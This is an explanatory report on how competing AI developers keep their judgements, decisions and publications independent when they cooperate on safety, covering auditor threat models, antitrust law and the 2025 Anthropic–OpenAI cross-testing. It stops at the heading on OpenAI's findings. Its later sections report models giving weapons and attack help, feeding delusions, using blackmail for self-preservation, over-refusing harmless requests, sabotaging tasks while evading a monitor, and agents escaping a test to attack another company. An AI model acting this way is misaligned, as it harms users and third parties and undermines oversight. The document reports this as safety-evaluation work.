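# Independence safeguards in AI safety partnerships between competing developers

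## Forms of partnership and three kinds of independence

Competing AI developers sometimes cooperate on safety by testing one another's models, writing papers together or using one another's computers, while competing for the same customers, staff and investors. Independence safeguards are the rules, contract terms and institutions that keep each company's decisions and findings its own in these partnerships. A company that needs something from a competitor may judge it too gently, and one that profits from a competitor's embarrassment may judge it too harshly. Outsiders who read the findings can't easily detect either bias.

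The companies in question are frontier developers, which train some of the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at models that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* (2025). The looser definition is more useful for questions about partnership because a count of arithmetic steps is a poor measure of what a model can do.

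A safety evaluation puts a model into a prepared situation and records what it does. Some evaluations are short, such as one that OpenAI (2025) ran on Anthropic's models and its own. Testers put a password in the model's standing instructions, try a series of tricks to extract it, and count how often the model withholds the password. Others run to dozens of exchanges. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios in which a model controls something such as a city's water supply, while a second model writes everything that happens to the first. The testers want to know what the model would try to do given the chance. The results do not show how often it would get that chance in ordinary use, and both companies warn against reading them that way.

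In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and each reported on the exercise. Bowman and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, give two reasons why a competitor might find problems that a model's maker missed. Building test scenarios involves so many free choices that no single team can cover them all. Much of the work also stays inside the companies, unpublished or published late, so each team's blind spots last. A third reason follows from a detail in OpenAI's report. Some of its test conversations came from people who had been attacking particular models, and the company then replayed those conversations against other models, which might have weaknesses that the set never touches. Because a test collection fits the models it was developed on, a rival's collection tests for different weaknesses. However, the rival knows the model less well than its maker does,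 which OpenAI gave as one reason for not attempting exact comparisons.

### What the partners share

Partnerships between developers take five main forms.

| Form | What the partners share | What each side still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-testing: each runs its safety tests on the other's models | API access (use of a model through its owner's servers), sometimes with outer safety filters off; results ahead of publication | Which tests to run, and what to do about the faults in its own model |
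| Jointly written papers | Ideas, drafts, sometimes experimental data, and the credit | Whether to follow the paper's advice |
| Joint safety board: a committee that reviews the training or release of models | Confidential evidence about unreleased models, and votes | Everything, if the board only advises; not release, if the board has a veto |
| Pooled research fund | Money, and the choice of who receives it | Its own training, releases and in-house research |
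| One partner's use of the other's computing | Chips, servers, and some knowledge of the tenant's plans and workload | On paper, all research and release decisions; in practice, only what the supply of chips allows |

The forms of partnership differ most in how much they constrain a company's own decisions. A joint paper constrains them very little, since a company can sign a recommendation and then ignore it. A shared fund also has little effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose early members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started one with $10 million, which is too little to influence any of them. A board with a veto can control when a model is released, and Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint board to review releases. Computing agreements are harder to classify, because the contract may leave every decision to the customer, but a customer that cannot get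 chips cannot train its models on schedule.

A sixth form, a shared standards body, may be on its way. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* expected the three companies to go ahead without government oversight and launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Members of such a body would write the rules together, which none of the five older forms involves.

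No two frontier developers appear to have published an agreement that combines a safety board, a publication commitment and shared computing. These parts exist in separate arrangements, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

### Decision, judgement and publication

When a company in a partnership announces that it remains independent, it usually means that it still makes its own decisions, which is one of three kinds of independence.

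Decision independence means that each developer decides on its own training, releases and pauses without needing its partner's consent or facing pressure from it. Judgement independence means that testers and reviewers can reach an unwelcome finding without losing pay, access or position. Publication independence means that findings reach the public without a veto by the company they concern.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, agree to test each other's next models. Both have decision independence, because neither needs the other's consent to train or release a model. But Birch trains its models in data centres it leases from Alder, and the lease is due for renewal. Birch's management has told the head of its testing team that a harsh report would hurt the renewal talks, so she writes a mild one. Birch has lost judgement independence, though no clause in the testing agreement affects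 it. Birch has also lost publication independence, and this loss is visible in the agreement, which lets Alder approve any text about Alder's model before publication.

If the approval clause were removed, the report would appear on time but be as mild as before. If the clause stayed but Birch moved to another landlord, the team would write a harsh report that nobody outside the two companies would read. If the clause were removed, Birch moved, and a joint board were given a veto over releases, the testers could write and publish what they liked, but neither company could decide alone when to ship.

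The three kinds of independence therefore need separate safeguards, and a strong promise on one is no evidence about the others. Each kind also comes in degrees. A company's contractual right to remove stated kinds of information from a report before publication, called a redaction right, need not end publication independence. Much depends on whether the company can cut a passage because it is embarrassing. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has terms with OpenAI that try to prevent this. As quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential material, but not the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

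### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors have worked on the problem of judgement for much longer than AI developers have. An auditor is paid by the company whose accounts they check, so the profession had to spell out what independence could mean in that position. The current international code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, which auditors have traditionally called independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that would compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding any situation so serious that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

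That third party is a hypothetical person who need not be an accountant but knows enough to weigh the matter, and who has all the facts that the auditor knew or could reasonably have known. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the standards for audits of American public bodies. GAO's *Independence* draws the same distinction and adds a strict rule for using it. A threat is unacceptable if it could affect the auditor's judgement, or if the third party would think it could.

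The second half is there because nobody can inspect a state of mind, but people can check contracts, shareholdings and reporting lines. Appearance is a proxy for state of mind, and it can be wrong in both directions. Birch's head of testing might have written an honest report despite the lease. If the lease had been secret, her mild report would have looked independent.

A recent dispute shows how the test applies to AI. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations that would assess its models. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they spoke to. It also noted that researchers who investigated OpenAI after a security incident in July were at first given only two days on site, and eventually had six. GAO's examples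 of undue influence on an auditor include outside interference in staff assignments and unreasonable time limits. The critics therefore have a case that the assessors do not appear independent, but they have not shown that any assessor biased a finding. The same test applies to the critics, since the parent company of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI, as the magazine disclosed.

### The auditors' list of threats

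IESBA lists five types of threat to independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. GAO lists seven, with much overlap. Both bodies wrote for auditors and their clients, so the threats need some adapting before they apply to two AI developers.

Self-interest is the danger that a financial or other interest sways a judgement. GAO's examples include an audit firm that depends too heavily on one client's fees and a team member who is negotiating for a job with the client. An auditor's interest lies mostly in pleasing the client, but a developer testing a competitor's model can benefit from either a good or a bad result. Birch gains customers if Alder's model looks unsafe, but it also loses money if it owns shares in Alder. The job example applies to developers too, since a researcher who tests a competitor's model may want to work there next year.

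Self-review arises when people assess something that rests on their own earlier work. If two teams write a paper recommending a training method, Alder adopts it, and Birch then tests the resulting model, neither team wants the method to fail. Software can pose a subtler threat of this kind, which IESBA says may arise when accountants who work inside companies rely on technology that their own organisation's expertise helped to create. In the 2025 exercise, Bowman and colleagues used a Claude model to score the conduct of both Claude and OpenAI models. They hid the models' identities from it, except in rare cases when a model named itself. That removes the crudest favouritism, but a model acting as judge may still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

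Advocacy means promoting the other side's position until objectivity suffers. Developers who campaign together for self-regulation have an incentive to avoid damning test results for either company's model, because such results would undermine their shared case.

The familiarity threat, which grows with time, is the risk that a long or close relationship makes a reviewer too sympathetic to the other side or too ready to accept its work. Frontier safety research is a small field, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so reviewers may already know the people whose work they review. People who have exchanged drafts for two years tend to interpret an ambiguous transcript favorably. The same closeness lets them ask the right questions, so rotating the testers has a drawback.

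Intimidation covers pressure that deters a reviewer from acting objectively, and under IESBA's definition perceived pressure is enough. The usual threat to an auditor is dismissal, but between developers it is retaliation. Alder can respond to a harsh report by writing one about Birch, withdrawing API access or charging Birch more for servers. Birch's team may take these possibilities into account even if Alder never mentions them.

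Joint safety boards create another threat on GAO's list, the management participation threat. An auditor who votes on the audited body's board has become one of its managers. By the same logic, a Birch executive who votes to release Alder's model can no longer assess that release from outside. The same seat also raises a conflict of interest. IESBA's first example of such a conflict is a person who holds governance positions in two organisations and learns secrets in one that would help the other.

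An accountant first identifies the threat, then judges whether it is at an acceptable level. If it is not, the accountant removes its cause, applies a safeguard or declines the work. IESBA accepts that declining is sometimes the only option. GAO's safeguards include having a second audit organisation repeat part of the work and removing a person with a conflict from the team. Two developers could easily adopt either one, but enforcement would be harder to copy. Accountants answer to professional bodies that monitor and discipline them, whereas AI testers have no such profession and would face no professional sanction for ignoring these steps.

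### A competitor as reviewer

A third-party evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is an outside organisation that tests models but does not sell a rival one. Demand for such evaluators is growing. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

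A third party's weakness is that it depends on the developer, which selects it and controls its access to anything of value. A Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that experts have this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some third parties also help to build what they assess, which an auditor would recognise as self-review. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will help to debug training runs, and OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

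A competitor has fewer of these problems. It employs people who build and break similar models every day, pays them itself, and doesn't depend on the arrangement to stay in business. But it gains from bad news about the other company, so it has a reason to be harsh, and it may also hold back for fear of retaliation. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out. In a reciprocal arrangement, where each company holds a draft report on the other, both are more comfortable if the two reports are lenient.

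Access also differs between forms of partnership. NDTV reported that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and use of internal systems at Anthropic, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. A company would probably not offer that to a competitor. IESBA forbids accountants to use a client's confidential information for their own firm's advantage, but a rival's engineers cannot unlearn a training method they have seen. In the 2025 exercise, both sides tested models already on the market through an API, and Bowman and colleagues could not run tests that needed the models' private reasoning text. Limiting access in this way protects trade secrets but gives testers less information.

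Praise from a competitor runs against its commercial interest, which makes it more credible than praise from a third party that depends on the company it is testing, unless the two competitors are trading favours. Criticism from a competitor needs support from another source, ideally someone with no stake in the result who can rerun the test. Rerunning it is possible only if the tester releases its materials, as Anthropic was doing in 2025 with some of its own, including its SHADE-Arena benchmark.

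## What the law lets competing developers decide together

Developers that work together on safety have both legal and safety reasons to insist that each decides for itself. Competition law requires rivals to decide separately what to build and when to sell it. Companies that make these decisions together risk heavy damages and, in the worst cases, criminal charges. A clause preserving decision independence may therefore be intended more to limit legal risk than to improve safety. Competition law has little bearing on judgement independence or publication independence.

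### Agreement and restraint

The central American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between separate companies that restrain trade. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. If Alder, one of this report's two imaginary developers, delays a model because its own testers found a fault, it has not broken section 1, even if the delay harms its customers. Birch, the other developer, can read about the delay and decide alone to wait as well. But if their executives assured each other in advance that both would wait, a court could find an agreement. The court does not need a signed document, and can infer the agreement from messages, meetings and conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

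The plaintiff must then show that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably, since almost any contract restrains somebody. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to joint slowdowns, describes the two tests courts use to decide this. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their effect on the market. These include price fixing, the best-known example, and "naked" limits on output, which serve only to restrict production. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm in a particular market. If the defendants respond by showing a benefit, such as a better product, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. The choice of test often decides the case, because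 plaintiffs usually win under the per se rule and usually lose under the rule of reason.

Safety is difficult to use as a defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of experts' views, drew on this case to argue that officials should never count safety gains as making up for lost competition. Developers can still argue that joint testing benefits competition by improving their products and giving customers more reason to buy them, but not that customers would be safer if the companies competed less.

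### Four joint acts

No court appears to have ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so any ranking of such agreements by legal risk is a forecast.

| Joint act | Likely treatment in the US | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | Rule of reason, with low risk for technical findings | Whether the results reveal unreleased products or launch plans |
| Agreeing a test method | Rule of reason, as a technical standard | Whether the method shuts out rivals, and whether its use is optional |
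| Agreeing a release threshold | Unsettled: either a safety standard or a limit on output | Who decides that a model has passed, and whether a company may release it anyway |
| Agreeing to slow down | Possibly illegal per se | Whether a court sees a purpose beyond the slowdown itself |

If Birch tells Alder about a trick that defeats its safety filters, the exchange resembles sharing information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* extends the comparison to model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but treats talks about capabilities, training investment and release timing as riskier. Cross-testing is also riskier when the model is unreleased, because the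 test reveals what a competitor will sell next as well as faults. Once a model is on sale, other customers could find the same faults. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only released ones, which lowered this risk.

Agreeing on a test method is ordinary standard-setting, which courts usually tolerate because common measures help buyers compare products. But companies can also use standards to exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) that the campaign was open to an antitrust claim. An AI test that only the largest companies can afford to run could similarly exclude smaller developers, even if no one manipulated the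 vote to adopt it.

A release threshold is harder to classify. Holland & Knight give the example of a rule that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass specified safety checks before its maker develops it further or releases it. If Alder and Birch publish the same threshold, but each judges alone whether its model has passed and remains free to release it, they have something close to a voluntary standard. If a joint board decides instead, competitors are voting on each other's output, so a joint board with a veto carries more antitrust risk than any other form of partnership, at least where its members sell competing products.

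A joint slowdown looks most like a naked limit on output. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow capabilities development collectively with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise might lead to the same delays, but either company could end its delay without breaking a promise to the other.

### Registered ventures and official guidance

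Congress has given some joint projects limited protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Congress extended the Act to standards organisations in 2004.

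Alder and Birch could register a joint laboratory that studies how to detect deception in models, but registration would not protect an agreement to slow down. The Act excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, except where the restriction protects the venture's confidential information or results. It also excludes exchanges of sales and pricing information that the project does not need. A standards organisation is protected only if it follows open and balanced procedures and offers a right of appeal, and that protection does not extend to the companies that take part.

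In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors without replacing them. A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would be most useful for a release threshold, where the law is least settled. However, as Mondaq points out, guidance binds only the agencies' own enforcement. A judge may find it persuasive, but it does not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

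### European rules

The EU's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is more explicit about innovation than the Sherman Act. The agreements it forbids include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement can break the rule by its object, which is similar to a per se offence in the United States, or by its effects.

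Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 in principle allows an exemption for even the worst agreements. The companies must show that their agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. A pact to slow down would be hard to justify as indispensable, since its members would have to explain why separate pauses or public regulation could not achieve the same result.

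The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements (agreements between competitors) are more detailed than anything now in force in the United States. They treat a technical standard as normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. Under the guidelines, a company that receives a competitor's sensitive plans and stays in the market is usually presumed to have used them unless it can show otherwise. A separate regulation exempts many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 percent, a limit that some pairs of frontier developers might exceed.

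The Commission applied Article 101 to technical development in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. The two companies and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to exceed it. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on dosing software. The case shows that lawful work on shared tools can be hard to separate from an unlawful agreement to limit performance. It also shows that competitors can use cooperation to make their products less safe than they would have been under competition.

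### The waiver dispute of 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, then common standards and development limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually agreements with other governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Holland & Knight note that this step needs no coordination with competitors. The common limits, which could cover the computing used in training and the use of AI to improve AI, do need coordination. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

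Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety requirements. His position is compatible with Amodei's, though commentators have treated the two as a disagreement. Companies can agree on test methods under present law and still need permission to agree on the pace of development. The requests also seem to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

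Officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption but more open to cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, compared regulation plus an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect leading developers from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and Mondaq reports that his department was considering updated guidance. His predecessor, Omeed Assefi, had already welcomed "creative solutions" at an event in April while promising to pursue unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

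Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors also opposed a formal exemption and thought guidance would help. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Others doubted the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse, and The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Gomez competes with those companies, so he also has an interest in the outcome, but he raised the question of who gets to write the rules, which doesn't depend on his motives.

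### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege a horizontal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, who they claim would get less for their money.

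The plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down for safety by agreement. They accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

Their evidence consists of public statements and press reports, with no leaked messages or minutes. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the same-day approving replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance. They also argue that requesting a waiver shows the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. Stan adds that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

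The alleged agreement is the weak point in the case, at least on the public record. Musk replied "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). People can share an opinion about how fast an industry should move without promising one another anything. Lehane's confirmation is stronger evidence of joint work, but that work might have concerned standards rather than speed. Internal documents could settle the matter if the case gets far enough for them to be disclosed.

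The case appears to be at an early stage. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on November 16 that a federal judge in California had refused to separate SpaceXAI from a proposed class action by AI users, apparently this one. Such a ruling settles who stays in the case but not whether the companies made an agreement. The suit may already have made some developers more careful about what they praise in public. Friendly guidance from the Justice Department would still leave a company exposed to suits like this one, because private plaintiffs don't need an official's permission to sue.

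### Arrangements among several companies

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is the most established channel between the companies. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists among its aims safety research, best practices and sharing information with industry, governments and academics. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities and threats fit the 2014 cybersecurity model well, but capabilities are more delicate because a warning that a new model can help with a dangerous task also gives competitors information about the product.

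The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would go further. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which draws on reporting by The Information, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, alongside the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As of mid-November 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched SAFA or published a charter.

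Its governance is just as unsettled. Candidates for chief executive reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, was reportedly on the shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, the companies had not yet contacted some of these people. Barnes and Christiano would both bring expertise, but each would also have a conflict of interest. Barnes would help set qualifications for auditors while leading an organisation that evaluates models, and Christiano would advise on rules for a company whose parent foundation he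 helps govern.

Membership affects both competition and independence. According to the same account, the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, and some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination, so Meta's absence may suit both sides. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money for such a body. If the founders also control appointments, SAFA's staff would face a self-interest threat.

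FINRA, the brokers' organisation on which the companies are modelling SAFA, works under a federal statute, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. That supervision shields much of FINRA's rule-making from antitrust suits. The AI companies initially wanted federal oversight too, but the White House told them to find consensus within the industry first. Under the current plan, SAFA would have neither a statute nor a supervising agency, so a court would treat it as an ordinary group of competitors. It would be safest if it kept its standards voluntary and open to outsiders.

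The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 involves the government more visibly but does not provide such supervision. The accord is voluntary, and each signatory can carry out its promised external audit without the others. Administration officials have since met with the signatories, but an official's presence does not amount to permission. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that even tacit approval would not have given the companies immunity.

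### The fear of being the only careful one

Many developers worry more about too little coordination than too much. In July 2026 senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In November OpenAI complained that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It pointed to its pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models at "a real competitive cost".

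OpenAI proposed thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. It prefers to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. At the first threshold, the main test would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures over time, although it regards them as commercially sensitive. Publishing figures for everyone is not an agreement, but the subscribers' lawsuit shows how plaintiffs might present this as an invitation to one.

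OpenAI's complaint combines two problems that need different remedies, a lack of information and a temptation to race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety pause is worth 6 to Alder because it prevents accidents. The pause costs Alder 10 in lost business if Birch carries on, but only 2 if both pause. Compared with nobody pausing, Alder is 4 worse off if it pauses alone and 4 better off if both pause. The outcome also depends on how much Alder would gain by carrying on while Birch pauses.

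If that gain is 3, Alder prefers to pause whenever it can trust Birch to do the same. Reliable information about Birch's standards may be enough, and the companies can lawfully supply much of it by publishing their standards and letting outsiders check them. If the gain is 7, Alder does best by racing while Birch pauses. Better information then makes matters worse, because Alder can speed up when it learns that Birch has paused. Only an enforceable rule on pace would help, and that is the kind of agreement between rivals that section 1 is most likely to forbid.

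OpenAI's remark about not knowing others' standards fits the first case, and its concern that cautious companies will be at a competitive disadvantage fits the second. The September pause shows that a leading developer can stop alone, but OpenAI gave no figure for what it lost, and one pause is little evidence of whether a company could withstand repeated ones. OpenAI also has a stake in the remedy, since a shared standard built on its preferred measure might suit its own models.

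Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. He is probably right about faults that customers can see. A company whose model leaks its customers' data will lose business to a more careful one. If the companies agreed on a common level of care, they would have less reason to be careful, as happened among the German carmakers. Companies that decide separately are also more likely to keep the variety of test methods that makes cross-testing useful.

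Kanter's argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers choosing between ChatGPT and Claude have little reason to pay more, or wait longer, to prevent that kind of damage. If developers make safety decisions separately, they can all end up less careful than they would like to be, and publishing standards may not be enough to change their incentives.

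A law that applies to every developer would deal with this problem without asking rivals to police one another. Companies may lawfully campaign together for such a law, because American courts protect joint petitions to government even when the petitioners hope to gain from the result. Until one passes, an outside evaluator could check each company's standards and publish the findings. But if the evaluator privately passed one company's release plans to another, courts could treat it as the centre of a conspiracy.

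## Joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Testing a competitor's released models carries little antitrust risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so publicly once. In June and early July 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and on August 27 they published separate reports. Both companies have since released several newer generations of models, so the results are not a guide to current products. But the exercise is still the best public record of how two frontier developers behave when they evaluate each other's models.

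### How the 2025 exercise worked

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, usually with their reasoning switched on. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
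|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public API, with some outer safety filters relaxed | Public API, with some outer safety filters relaxed |
| The models' reasoning text | Hidden from the testers | Visible to the testers, who quoted it |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming |
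| Grading | Claude models, plus manual review | Automatic graders, plus manual review |

The testers used the API, so they tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that come with ChatGPT or the Claude app. Each company also relaxed some of its API filters, which would otherwise have interfered with the tests. The results therefore apply to models with some of their protections removed.

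Each company chose from its existing in-house tests and changed them little. The two exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings about either company's models, according to Bowman and colleagues. Neither company has described any changes that followed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped to arrange the exercise, and Apollo had helped OpenAI design one set of tests, but there was no outside referee to check the scoring or insist on publication.

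### Anthropic's findings

Anthropic's largest experiment used a version of Claude Opus 4, with its usual refusals removed, as an automated auditor. The auditor invented a setting, played the user and pressed the target model over many exchanges, and another Claude model then scored the conversation. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Every conversation started from one of 250 prompts, a set Anthropic called fairly arbitrary, so only clear differences between models are meaningful, not the absolute scores.

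GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the worst results. When their standing instructions encouraged it, both models gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as making improvised bombs, shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web and planning attacks on sporting events. Some requests needed a flimsy excuse or a few attempts, but simply asking was usually enough. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 agreed to move the savings of a fictional 68-year-old widow into risky products that would roughly triple her fees. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it resisted more and often needed a better pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

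Every model except o3 also had problems with sycophancy, meaning that it agreed with users and praised them too much. In the most serious cases, models encouraged beliefs that looked delusional. They typically suggested at first that the user seek help, then began encouraging the beliefs after a few more messages. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, but o3 also helped a simulated cancer patient document a supposed murder plot by their oncologist, and never raised the possibility of paranoia.

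OpenAI's reasoning models had a more mixed record in other tests. In fictional scenarios that tempt a model to protect itself by blackmail, o3 used blackmail in 9 percent of samples and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic had altered the scenarios for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with those for the other models. o3 also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 percent of the alarming situations the auditor created, compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

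Anthropic's own models had the worse result in SHADE-Arena, succeeding at sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's. This benchmark gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, which it must complete without alerting a second model that is monitoring it. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to general skill with tools, and warned that its software had probably hindered OpenAI's models by discarding their hidden reasoning between turns.

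The main auditing experiment had a similar problem. Anthropic had built the software for Claude and made OpenAI's models call tools through plain text instead of the usual API functions. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 percent of all transcripts. Anthropic thought this made little difference to the results on misuse and sycophancy but made those on deception and self-preservation harder to interpret, and it published no scores for the latter two from this experiment.

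### OpenAI's findings

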